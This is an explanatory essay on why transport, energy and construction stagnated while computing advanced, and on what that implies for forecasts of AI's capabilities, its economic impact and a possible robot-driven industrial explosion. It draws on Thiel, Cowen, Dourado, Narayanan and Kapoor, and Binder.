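# Why physical infrastructure stagnated while computing surged, and what that implies for AI timelines

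## The puzzle and the two kinds of AI timeline

In rich countries since about 1970, computers have improved by a factor of many millions, while transport, energy supply and construction have changed little by the usual measures and have gotten worse by some of them. People who forecast artificial intelligence disagree about what this implies. AI runs on computers, so one might expect it to improve as they do. But to change how people travel, build and heat their homes, AI has to work through industries that have long changed slowly, and some people think AI forecasts should be more modest for that reason.

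A few figures show the size of the gap. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, held about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches a chip uses to compute. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip of 2024, holds 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon, about 90 million times as many. The Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, cruised at roughly 85 percent of the speed of sound, about the same as today's Boeing 787. Americans used about 330 million British thermal units of energy per person in 1970 and about 280 million in 2023. According to official US statistics, the average construction worker produced about 40 percent less in 2020 than in 1970, adjusted for inflation.

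These figures measure different kinds of things. Energy use per person can fall because houses are better insulated, which nobody would call a failure, or because factories have moved abroad. A transistor count is an engineering quantity, several steps removed from anything a household buys. Still, chips have improved far more than aeroplanes by any measure.

### Measuring progress

The doubling time of a quantity is how long it takes to double at a steady rate of growth. Going from 2,300 transistors to 208 billion takes a little over 26 doublings. Over 53 years, that is one doubling every two years, or growth of about 41 percent a year. An economy that grows at 2 percent a year needs 35 years to double.

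Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed the pattern in 1965 and predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to every two years. Moore's law, as this became known, is a trend in one industry's achievements, not a physical law, and chipmakers spent more and more money to sustain it.

Nobody can count transistors in a building firm or a whole economy, so economists compare output with what goes into producing it. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people find better methods, but it also rises when employers simply buy more equipment for each worker. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, separates the two. The standard calculation is

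growth of TFP = growth of output − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of hours worked,

where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third. Suppose a building firm's output grows by 3 percent in a year, its stock of machinery by 3 percent and its hours by 1 percent. Its labour productivity has risen by 2 percent. Its TFP has risen by 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3 percent, and the remaining 0.7 points came from each worker having more machinery to use. TFP is the nearest thing economists have to a statistic for technical progress, but it is a remainder, so every error in the other numbers ends up in it. If statisticians miss an improvement in quality, TFP misses it too.

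### Bits and atoms

The habit of describing the contrast as one between "bits" and "atoms" comes mostly from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and was the first outsider to put money into Facebook. The pair of words is older (Nicholas Negroponte of MIT used it in the 1990s), but Thiel attached it to a claim about stagnation. He set out that claim in an essay, "The End of the Future", which *National Review* published on 3 October 2011, according to The Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?*

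Part of Thiel's essay was about the speed of travel. *Whither Hence?* (Pollack, 2011) quotes the passage, in which he wrote, "We are no longer moving faster," and argued that ships, railways, cars and aeroplanes had made travel faster for centuries until the increase stopped. Another part, reproduced in Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel*, used incomes to judge technological progress. If technology advances, people should grow richer, other things being equal, so if incomes have hardly grown, perhaps technology has hardly advanced. This inference is attractive because incomes are much easier to count than inventions. However, it overlooks technology that works but has not yet made anyone richer, which matters a good deal for AI.

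Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, made the same case in a manifesto, *What happened to the future?* Its best-known line, quoted in Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*, was "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", a reference to the limit on Twitter posts at the time. The firm observed that transatlantic journeys were getting longer for the first time since the Industrial Revolution, and that putting a kilogram into orbit cost about $19,000, hardly less than in the 1960s. It also had reservations about computers. Few technologies had ever improved as quickly as processors, yet their effect on the productivity statistics was "difficult to detect", and nothing resembling a general artificial intelligence existed. Some of this is now out of date. The firm expected SpaceX to cut launch costs about tenfold, and SpaceX has since come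 close.

Thiel gave his plainest explanation in 2015, when he told the economist Tyler Cowen that "bits were unregulated and atoms were regulated" (*Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, Conversations with Tyler). He said a software company might start with $100,000, while getting a new drug past the US regulator cost about a billion dollars. He added that failure in a field leads to more failure, since no sensible parent would urge a child into nuclear engineering after the industry had stagnated for decades. He called AI "slightly overhyped".

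Ten years later, Thiel's view had changed, but not by much. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he listed the fields that had progressed since the 1970s as computers, the internet, mobile phones, crypto and "maybe now AI". He accepted that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse well enough to pass for a person. He thought AI was more likely to replace human labour than to complement it, and was not big enough to close the US budget deficit. But he also thought that a society with no other source of growth would be crazy to refuse AI.

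Critics have disputed both halves of the thesis. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* rejects the split between digital and physical technology, on the ground that digital technology reshapes physical industries such as logistics, farming and drug discovery. This is partly right, but the essay offers examples and no measurements, and the construction figures suggest that at least one very large industry has not been reshaped. The vocabulary also has a simpler problem, which is that chips are physical too. They are made in some of the most expensive factories in the world, and the ninety-million-fold gain in transistors came from advances in physical manufacturing, so the slow technologies cannot be slow just because they are physical.

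Heer (2025), in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, attacks Thiel's account of what caused the stagnation. Heer grants that the idea of stagnation is reasonable, and notes that left-wing historians, including Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner, also date a long downturn to the early 1970s. But he objects that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut taxes and regulation in the 1980s and, by Thiel's own account, the stagnation continued. This is evidence against blaming big government in general, but weaker evidence against blaming particular rules, such as those for licensing reactors or approving drugs, which a tax cut doesn't change. One can also accept that physical technology slowed without accepting any of Thiel's explanation.

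### Capability timelines and impact timelines

In July 2012 Thiel debated Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, at a conference in Aspen. Barnett (2012) published the exchange in *Transcript*, and the two men talk past each other for much of it. Schmidt said that Moore's law had another decade or so to run, and that people would end up with devices that answered their questions and helped them through life, "the perfect buddy". Thiel said that the median American wage had been flat since 1973, after rising sixfold in the forty years before. (The sixfold figure makes the earlier period look better than it was, because 1932 was near the bottom of the Depression.) When Schmidt replied that technology does not determine economic policy, Thiel took him to be saying that technology had become completely disconnected from the economy.

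Both could have been right. Schmidt's forecast of a machine that answers questions has come true, and it didn't depend on the median wage. Forecasts about AI run into the same confusion unless they keep two dates apart. A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work, such as a structural engineer's calculations. An impact timeline is a forecast of when AI will have changed output, jobs or the physical world by a given amount, such as halving the cost of a bridge. The best-known capability forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost.

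Driverless cars show how far apart the dates can be. In his conversation with Cowen, Thiel named them as the sort of invention, on the boundary between information technology and the physical world, that might begin to end the stagnation. In October of the same year, Google's driverless-car project, now called Waymo, sent a blind man alone through Austin, Texas, in a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Ten years later, Waymo had about 2,500 cars in a country with more than 280 million registered vehicles.

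Slow adoption explains only part of the decade. The 2015 car could handle certain streets that its engineers knew well, but Waymo needed years of further work before it trusted its cars to carry strangers, drive at night and handle heavy traffic. The rest of the time went to getting permits, mapping, setting up depots and reducing the cost of each vehicle. A capability date therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies the task, conditions and price, and people who disagree about "when AI will drive" may only have different tasks in mind.

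### The argument from stagnation

With the two dates separated, the case for tempering AI forecasts can go into three steps:

1. Physical technology in the rich countries slowed after about 1970.
2. The causes of that slowdown also apply to AI, or to what AI must pass through in order to matter.
3. So forecasts of AI should be later, or the effects they predict should be smaller.

Thiel has never set out the argument in this form, and it is unclear whether he would accept its conclusion. He did say at Aspen that "we should look to the last 40 years as clues for the future", which is the idea behind the argument. But he told Cowen that the stagnation would not automatically continue or end, because that depended on what people chose to do.

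Most of the difficulty is in premise 2, which contains two claims. The first is that whatever slowed progress in aircraft and power stations will also slow progress in AI capability. This could happen because useful ideas become harder to find as a field matures, or because AI developers cannot get enough chips, electricity and buildings. The second is that even if AI improves as fast as its developers hope, its impact will still depend on planning offices, building sites, hospitals and power grids that move at their old pace.

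Which of these to believe depends on what caused the slowdown. Thiel distinguishes two kinds of explanation in a 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient. The "nature" explanation is that scientists made the easy discoveries and then ran out of ideas. The "nurture" explanation, which he prefers, is that the culture became averse to risk and held science back with bureaucracy and regulation. If the nature explanation is right, AI research should run into the same trouble as any other field, which supports the claim about capability. If the main cause is regulation of the physical world, which software largely escaped for fifty years, AI could go on improving, and the delay would come when somebody tried to use it to build a reactor or test a drug.

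The two timelines are partly linked, because AI itself depends on physical infrastructure. Thiel made this point to The Spectator, saying that regulation weighs on the physical part of the economy and that it is hard to add power. Data centres need electricity, and if utilities cannot supply it in time, rules written for power lines and generating stations will slow the training of AI models. Those rules would then delay AI's capability as well as its impact.

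Even so, either claim can be true without the other. Suppose AI can soon design an apartment block as well as an architect can, but the city still takes three years to approve the plans and the builder takes another two to put it up. The capability arrives on time, but its impact is late. Or suppose shortages of chips and power hold AI back by five years, but it then spreads within months because it reaches people as software on machines they already own. Here the impact is late only because the capability was. The first case offers no comfort to someone worried about what a very capable system might do on the day it first exists. An economist forecasting output in 2035 might not care which case came true.

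A delay in capability always delays the impacts that depend on it, but a delay in impacts slows capability only by reducing the money available to develop it. Developers buy chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect them to earn more, so if customers were slow to find uses for AI, developers would have less to spend on the next model. In the same interview, Thiel compared that possibility to the 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable and then had to cut back. He did not expect it to happen, and his working assumption was that the AI boom would continue.

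The step from premise 2 to the conclusion also depends on how the forecaster arrived at the original date. Someone who assumed that AI would transform construction as soon as it could read a blueprint has left out the time it takes to get permits and pour concrete, and should move the date back. But a forecaster who extrapolated from how fast AI has improved, or how fast firms have adopted it, has used a record that already reflects many of these shortages and hesitations. Pushing that forecast back again because of what happened to aeroplanes would count the same delays twice, unless there is some reason to think the obstacles will get worse.

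## The case that slow sectors will hold AI back

Most people who make this case expect AI to keep improving but doubt that it will make much difference to hospitals, planning offices and universities, which are large and have seldom changed quickly for any technology. Their forecasts are therefore mostly timelines for AI's impact, although one version, by two computer scientists at Princeton, is also partly about its capabilities.

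### Cost disease

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and an enthusiastic user of AI, begins *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025) with cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to become more expensive and take a growing share of spending. William Baumol and William Bowen described it in the 1960s in a study of the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's day, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods.

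Suppose an economy has 100 workers, who each produce one unit a year of either software or patient care. People want equal amounts of the two, so 50 workers do each job and the economy produces 50 units of both. Then AI doubles each programmer's output. Producing equal amounts now takes 67 carers and 33 programmers, and output rises by 33 percent, to 67 units of each. A second doubling raises output by 20 percent, a third by 11 percent and a fourth by 6 percent. Output can never exceed 100 units of each, however productive programmers become, because there are only 100 people to provide care. Since both jobs pay the same wage, after four doublings a unit of care costs as much as 16 units of software, up from one, and care takes 94 percent of all spending.

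Coey (2025), using a similar economy of housing and code, points out that the stagnation comes from assuming that people want the two goods in fixed proportions. If people instead always spent half their income on each, 50 workers would stay in each job, and every doubling of programmers' productivity would raise living standards by 41 percent, measured by the geometric mean of the two quantities. Real demand is probably somewhere in between. The example also assumes that AI never makes carers more productive, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

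Tyler Cowen thinks AI will change the economy slowly. He estimates that government, higher education, health care and nonprofits make up 40 to 50 percent of US output, and he expects them to be "very slow to adjust" (Lichtenberg, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, May 2026). He expects AI to raise US growth from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent, while some people in Silicon Valley talk of 20 or 40 percent.

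The size of the slow sectors can't by itself explain growth of only 2.5 percent. If half the economy grew at 2 percent and the other half at 20, total growth would start at 11 percent. Cost disease would lower it over time, as the fast half's output became cheaper and took a smaller share of spending. For growth to start at 2.5 percent, something must hold back the fast half as well.

### When the other inputs run short

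Cowen argues that AI is only one of the things production needs. If AI multiplied the supply of good ideas for drugs by ten but the Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve new medicines in the US, kept working at its old pace, patients would see few of the extra drugs. In July 2025 Cowen told The Economist that the stronger AI is, the more the weaknesses of everything else matter, including energy, data, sluggish institutions and "human stupidity". He quoted these remarks in his Marginal Revolution post *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*.

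He takes the extreme version from the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of work, the worst performer determines the result. If AI does nine steps of a job perfectly and a person gets the tenth right 70 percent of the time, the job comes out right 70 percent of the time, and better AI on the other nine steps adds nothing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses a formal model to reach a similar conclusion, that growth speeds up only once AI has automated the vast majority of such weak links.

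But the same reasoning gives people a stronger motive to remove whatever is scarce. A slow drug regulator does much more harm when there are hundreds of good drugs to approve than when there are few. A firm whose AI does nine of ten steps perfectly will look hard for a way to automate the tenth. Cowen's evidence that institutions resist this kind of pressure is historical. Electricity took perhaps forty years to spread, though he expects AI to be faster, and growth in North America has usually stayed near 2 percent a year through every technology so far. He says he cannot fully explain why growth has been so steady, and he calls the extra half a percentage point of annual growth he expects from AI "very much a guess". After thirty years, it would make the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, which is worth having but seems modest for a world he describes as "very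 different".

Cowen's timeline is for AI's impact and covers a few decades, and he says explicitly that it doesn't rest on pessimism about the models. By July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), he was arguing that AGI already existed by the original definition of the term. His forecast was the same in May 2026 as in February 2025, although the models had improved in those fifteen months. This fits his view that better models will mostly run into the same obstacles, but it also means that no advance in AI can count as evidence against his forecast until it appears in the growth figures.

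### Obstacles that technology does not remove

Eli Dourado, an economist who works on ending the stagnation, asked in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (January 2023) what had stopped computers and the internet from transforming each of four large industries.

In housing, Dourado argued, costs in big cities are high mainly because local politics restricts land use. The internet had not displaced estate agents, who still took nearly 6 percent of the price of most homes. In energy, anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a nuclear plant or a transmission line faces years of reviews, opposition and lawsuits. In transport, US law had banned supersonic flight over land for fifty years, and the Biden administration opposed cutting freight train crews by even one person. In health care, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of what he called industry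 dysfunction. He accepted that AI could design better turbines and batteries and find drugs that replace surgery. But somebody still has to get permission to install the turbine and pay for the drug's trial, and he concluded that unless politics changes that, the stagnation will continue "no matter how good AI models get".

He was sure AI would disrupt one industry, media, which needs no environmental reviews and which the First Amendment keeps open to newcomers. But media is only about 2 percent of the world economy. He had grown up in Portugal with two television channels and by 2023 had perhaps a million times as much to watch and read, and he doubted that another millionfold increase would change his life much, if at all.

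Dourado wrote that as a teenager he tried to stream a clip of a surfer over a dial-up connection, got about one frame a second, and decided that online video would never work. Within years it did, but he argued that he would have been right if he had predicted only that online video would never contribute much to economic growth. The example may show how a capability can arrive without the expected impact, but this is hard to verify because most online video is free to watch, and GDP largely leaves out what people enjoy without paying for it.

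Broader productivity figures support Dourado's argument. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts US labour productivity growth during the 2010s, when smartphones and streaming spread, at about 1.5 percent a year, roughly half the rate of 1995 to 2004. Dourado is less convincing when he suggests that the earlier boom came from the opening of China rather than from digital technology. China joined the World Trade Organization only at the end of 2001, when the boom was already six years old. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026), an article from The Economist, attributes much of the American revival in the 1990s to retail, where computers transformed logistics and stock control. So computing has raised productivity in at least one large industry that moves physical goods, though reorganising warehouses requires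 fewer permits than building houses.

In a discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader accepted everything Dourado says about the four industries but argued that another industry, chipmaking, could outgrow them all. If chipmaking grew by 30 percent a year, it would become the main source of faster growth by about 2040, and at 100 percent a year by about 2030. This is possible, but customers would have to spend far more on chips. Worldwide chip sales were about $530 billion in 2023, so even the slower rate implies sales of some $46 trillion in 2040, well over a third of what the world produces today.

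Dourado's essay gave no dates, but in *Eli Dourado*, Jarvis asked him to look five years ahead. He said the models would keep getting better but would probably have minimal effect on the big physical industries. The effect might be larger, he said, if people did not sabotage AI in those industries as, in his view, they had sabotaged everything else. His proposed test was whether firms had begun to lay people off because a model could do their jobs. This is too strict, since a firm can also become more productive by getting more out of the same staff. His position seems to have changed little, as an August 2025 interview with him on the podcast The Generalist still covered why AI "might not automatically solve our productivity problems".

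Productivity statistics could prove both economists wrong, and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford thinks they have started to. Fortune (2026) reported his argument that US productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 and that businesses were moving from experiments with AI to "structural utility". He cautioned that only several more periods of growth could confirm the trend. His caution is sensible because productivity also jumped and fell back during the pandemic, an episode Syverson thinks was mostly a measurement artefact. The Economist's article, published the same month, cited a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and co-authors, which found that executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week and that nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in productivity. The two accounts are compatible if a few firms are far ahead of the rest, and Brynjolfsson describes a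 "small cohort" of users who finish in hours what used to take weeks. In that case, further productivity growth would depend heavily on how quickly the other firms can copy them.

### From invention to diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will take decades to spread through the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but slowly. They divide the process into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a tool that drafts court filings. Adoption is a lawyer's decision to use the tool. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, during which law firms reorganise their work and courts change their rules where necessary.

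A new AI capability can arrive quickly, but products that rely on it have to wait until it is reliable. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but exams mostly test the recall and application of written knowledge, which language models are very good at. To build a product that a law firm can trust, developers need to see how it fails in real use, and where failures are serious they can expand its use only gradually. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, whereas AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this real-world testing in each industry, or even in each firm.

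A hospital case shows why caution is reasonable. Epic, a maker of medical-records software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which in practice meant the doctor had already spotted it.

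Adoption takes time even when a product works and costs little. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Diffusion is even slower because it requires many people to change together. The standard example is the electrification of factories, which brought large gains only after owners redesigned the buildings.

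Later stages also affect earlier ones. Developers learn from use, so if hospitals are slow to adopt AI, the version that can safely do more of a nurse's work will arrive later. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore partly about capability. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't say that AI methods will stall, and they think impacts would be slow even if progress in methods could be "arbitrarily sped up".

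Critics have challenged the stages at several points. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, whose draft Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed, suggests that a flexible enough AI might adapt to a job without anyone redesigning the job around it. It also suggests that start-ups or lightly regulated countries might adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, raises the possibility that models could learn general skills in simulation and apply them to new tasks. Developers would then need far less practice in the field, which would weaken the main way slow adoption holds back capability, though building permits would take as long as before.

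*AI is not normal technology* (2026) concedes more on timing, calling Narayanan and Kapoor "closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it objects to the comparison with electricity, because earlier technologies helped people think and AI can do the thinking. It also cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and extrapolated that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. This finding puts the prediction about forecasting in serious doubt. The essay's evidence on persuasion is less direct, because it cites an experiment in which GPT-4 won debates, which is easier than getting people to harm themselves.

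Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of their critics in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argued that deployment is not the same as diffusion. ChatGPT can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, but almost a year after it first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on a given day. By their own account, though, use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. This weakens their example, because a product change overcame a barrier that had lasted most of a year.

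They also changed their minds about the widespread feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast. They had dismissed it as a cognitive bias, but now accepted that it had a real cause, since people no longer have to wait for access and must keep deciding whether to use each new capability. They thought this had probably made diffusion slightly faster. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, had argued that they paid too little attention to self-improving AI. They replied that better technical design would not remove obstacles outside the system, but acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI became able to improve itself.

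By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had accepted more about AI's capabilities but otherwise kept their position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), they criticised how Google had reported that a team of AI agents built an operating system for $916, but agreed that evidence was growing that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They still expected AI to affect jobs slowly, as did the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagreed with them about AI's dangers. They also noted that their argument about delay does not cover deliberate misuse, because an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

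## The case that AI will speed up physical production

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) argues that the size of the workforce has always limited how much people can build. Machines keep getting cheaper, but nobody can manufacture workers. A country that doubled its stock of factories today would get little for its money, because it would have nobody to staff the new ones. AI that controlled machines as well as people control their hands would remove the limit. Factories could make robots, the robots could build and staff more factories, and output could grow as fast as the whole system could copy itself. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses "industrial explosion" for any growth in which automated factories and robots build more of themselves, so that physical output doubles in a few years or less.

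Investors would have a strong reason to start. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock at a job that pays $30 an hour, it saves $720 a day and pays for itself in six weeks. This kind of growth also needs no new science once the robots exist. Economists usually assume that a rich country can grow only as fast as it finds better methods, because its workforce is roughly fixed. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who study growth under advanced AI, conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. So even if useful ideas have become harder to find since 1970, physical production could still speed up.

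### Three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar label a rough research note, describes three stages by which AI might speed up physical production. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI. First, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI can watch the job and advise each of them, while it also reorganises the factory. Then robots replace the workers, until automated factories can make everything they need, including more robots. Finally, engineers shrink the machines, because small things copy themselves faster than large ones, and eventually develop nanotechnology, in which microscopic devices assemble objects. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times might then fall to days or weeks, since a population of fruit flies can double in days.

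They expect all this to start after AI has begun to speed up its own software development, and to run more slowly at first. Office work leaves records that an AI can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. Developers can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as they have trained it, but even with a perfect robot design, they would need years to build millions of robots. Robots also improve more slowly. The computing power that AI chips provide per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while a comparable doubling for robots takes perhaps one to four years.

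Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could multiply physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before there are enough robots to do the work. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average worker, and AI might bring everyone up to their level. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so better organisation might triple output. Office workers who had lost their jobs might double the manual workforce. Multiplying the three factors gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten.

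The tripling looks too generous. In the third part of a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder notes that a factory more productive than 90 percent of its rivals gets only about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average one. About a third of that gap seems to come from things AI could supply, such as good management, so better organisation would add some 17 percent, and the total gain would be closer to fivefold than tenfold. Even that estimate assumes that doubling the number of workers could double output from the same machines.

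For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year from two rough calculations. First, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, so they would take about two years to produce value equal to their capital, and better management by AI might shorten that. Second, a $100,000 robot that did the work of six ordinary labourers would earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, which raises the estimate back to about a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

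### A growth rate from input-output tables

Binder replaces these sums with a much more detailed calculation based on input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. The column for aluminium smelting lists the ore, electricity and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and the column for aircraft includes the aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

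The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could grow if it put everything it made back into growth. With a single industry, whose machines make all goods including more machines, the method takes four steps:

1. The industry owns $100 million of capital and makes $150 million of goods a year.
2. It uses up $70 million of those goods as materials, parts and power.
3. It uses another $10 million to replace machines that have worn out.
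4. It has $70 million left, which it adds to its capital.

The output left after upkeep is 70 percent of the capital stock, so the industry grows at a rate of 70 percent a year. If new machines start work at once, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69) divided by 0.70, or about one year. If the owners consume half of the surplus, the rate falls to 35 percent and doubling takes two years.

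The calculation excludes wages because the machines need no staff. In today's economy, much of the extra $70 million of machinery would sit idle because there would be too few people to run it. According to Binder, this is why Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace old capital.

With many industries, one industry's surplus may be useless to another, since nobody can build a steel mill out of shoes. Von Neumann's method finds the mix of industries in which all of them can expand together, without any running short, at the highest possible rate. In symbols,

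x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where x lists the output of each industry and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials an industry uses up, D the worn-out capital it must replace and B the capital it needs to own. With one industry this reduces to g = (1 − A − D) ÷ B, which is the surplus divided by the capital.

In the first part of Binder's series, the fastest-growing mix of output is very different from that of a rich country today, with construction rising from about 5 percent of output to nearly 20 percent and machinery from 1 percent to 17. Because the calculation treats labour as cheap, the long fall in output per construction worker hardly affects it. More robots can make up for wasted labour on a building site, but delays are a more serious problem.

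### How fast output could double

Using tables for 402 industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy with American production methods of 2017 could double its output roughly every year. If the economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months. If it gave up fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

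The technical series shows how growth changes as Binder drops the more convenient assumptions. The table below converts its growth rates into the years output takes to double. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Factories run as now | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Robot labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost what Binder expects | 1.2 | 0.9 |
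| Mining and energy become dearer | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The bottom line is probably the one to use, because people will want to consume some of what the machines make. A forecaster who accepts every step of the argument should therefore expect output to double in two or three years rather than one.

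The results are also more sensitive to the price of robots than Binder suggests in the essay. Binder writes there that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. In the technical series, if robots cost ten times as much and need ten times as much computing, the growth rate falls by about two fifths. If factories are run as they are now, the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1.

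All these figures are for an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. In the second part of the series, Binder starts from the present American economy, holds consumption at today's level and calculates the fastest way to reach the fast-growing mix of industries. Binder measures growth by the output of utilities, because everything needs energy. That output doubles after about four years, and again after about two more. The first doubling is slow because the country makes few of the machines that make other machines, and because power stations need a great deal of capital. Running factories day and night helps, but construction delays and consumption offset most of the gain.

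In a simplified version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors initially put 13 percent of GDP into automated production, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 percent. Cutting the initial investment 130-fold adds only about seven years because even a small automated sector doubles every year or so and soon outgrows that investment.

These periods all start when AGI arrives, so they measure only how long its impact would take to follow. Binder does not forecast when AGI will arrive, and says only that nobody knows whether it will be in 2030 or 2050.

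### Frozen technology and building delays

Binder assumes that nothing improves after automation, and regards this as conservative. The third part of the series relaxes this assumption, but allows only methods that firms have already used. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months, before accounting for consumption. Some of the gain comes from doing without offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs, and some from returning to older methods. Manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the capital needed for each ton of steel. If workers are cheap to make, a 1947 mill with fifty of them can be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five and far more equipment. By this measure, the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Binder trusts the comparison for goods such as aluminium,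 which have changed little, but is less confident about more complex products.

Building delays lengthen the doubling time. In the one-industry example, it rises from one year to about a year and a half if new machines take a year to come into use, and to two years if they take two. Binder assumes modest delays, averaging six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The third part removes all permitting time, on the assumption that AGI eliminates it. It also counts only the time needed to make a turbine or a transformer, not the years a customer may spend in the queue for one. Leaving out the queues makes sense once the economy has built more turbine factories, but they would still exist in the first few years, so the first doubling could take longer than four years.

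A table of industries can also hide a shortage within one of them. In the discussion of Binder's first part, one reader argued that the most advanced chip factories might prevent yearly doublings because they are extremely complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so it could overbuild them, but conceded that the averages might hide a bottleneck.

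### Whether AGI would bring capable robots

The calculation assumes machines that can do manual work. Binder thinks AGI would provide them almost by definition, because an AI that could do every job people now do remotely, including animation and mechanical engineering, would have to be good at spatial reasoning, predicting how objects move and controlling things in real time. Robots need these same skills. Binder also thinks the hardware is nearly good enough already. Operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a simple two-part hook.

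Rodney Brooks takes nearly the opposite view in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks began building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992 and now runs a company that makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has long experience and a commercial interest. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual jobs as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. Developers train humanoids on videos of people at work or on recordings of people steering robots, and neither captures much of the sense of touch that human hands depend on. Nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry, where the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s.

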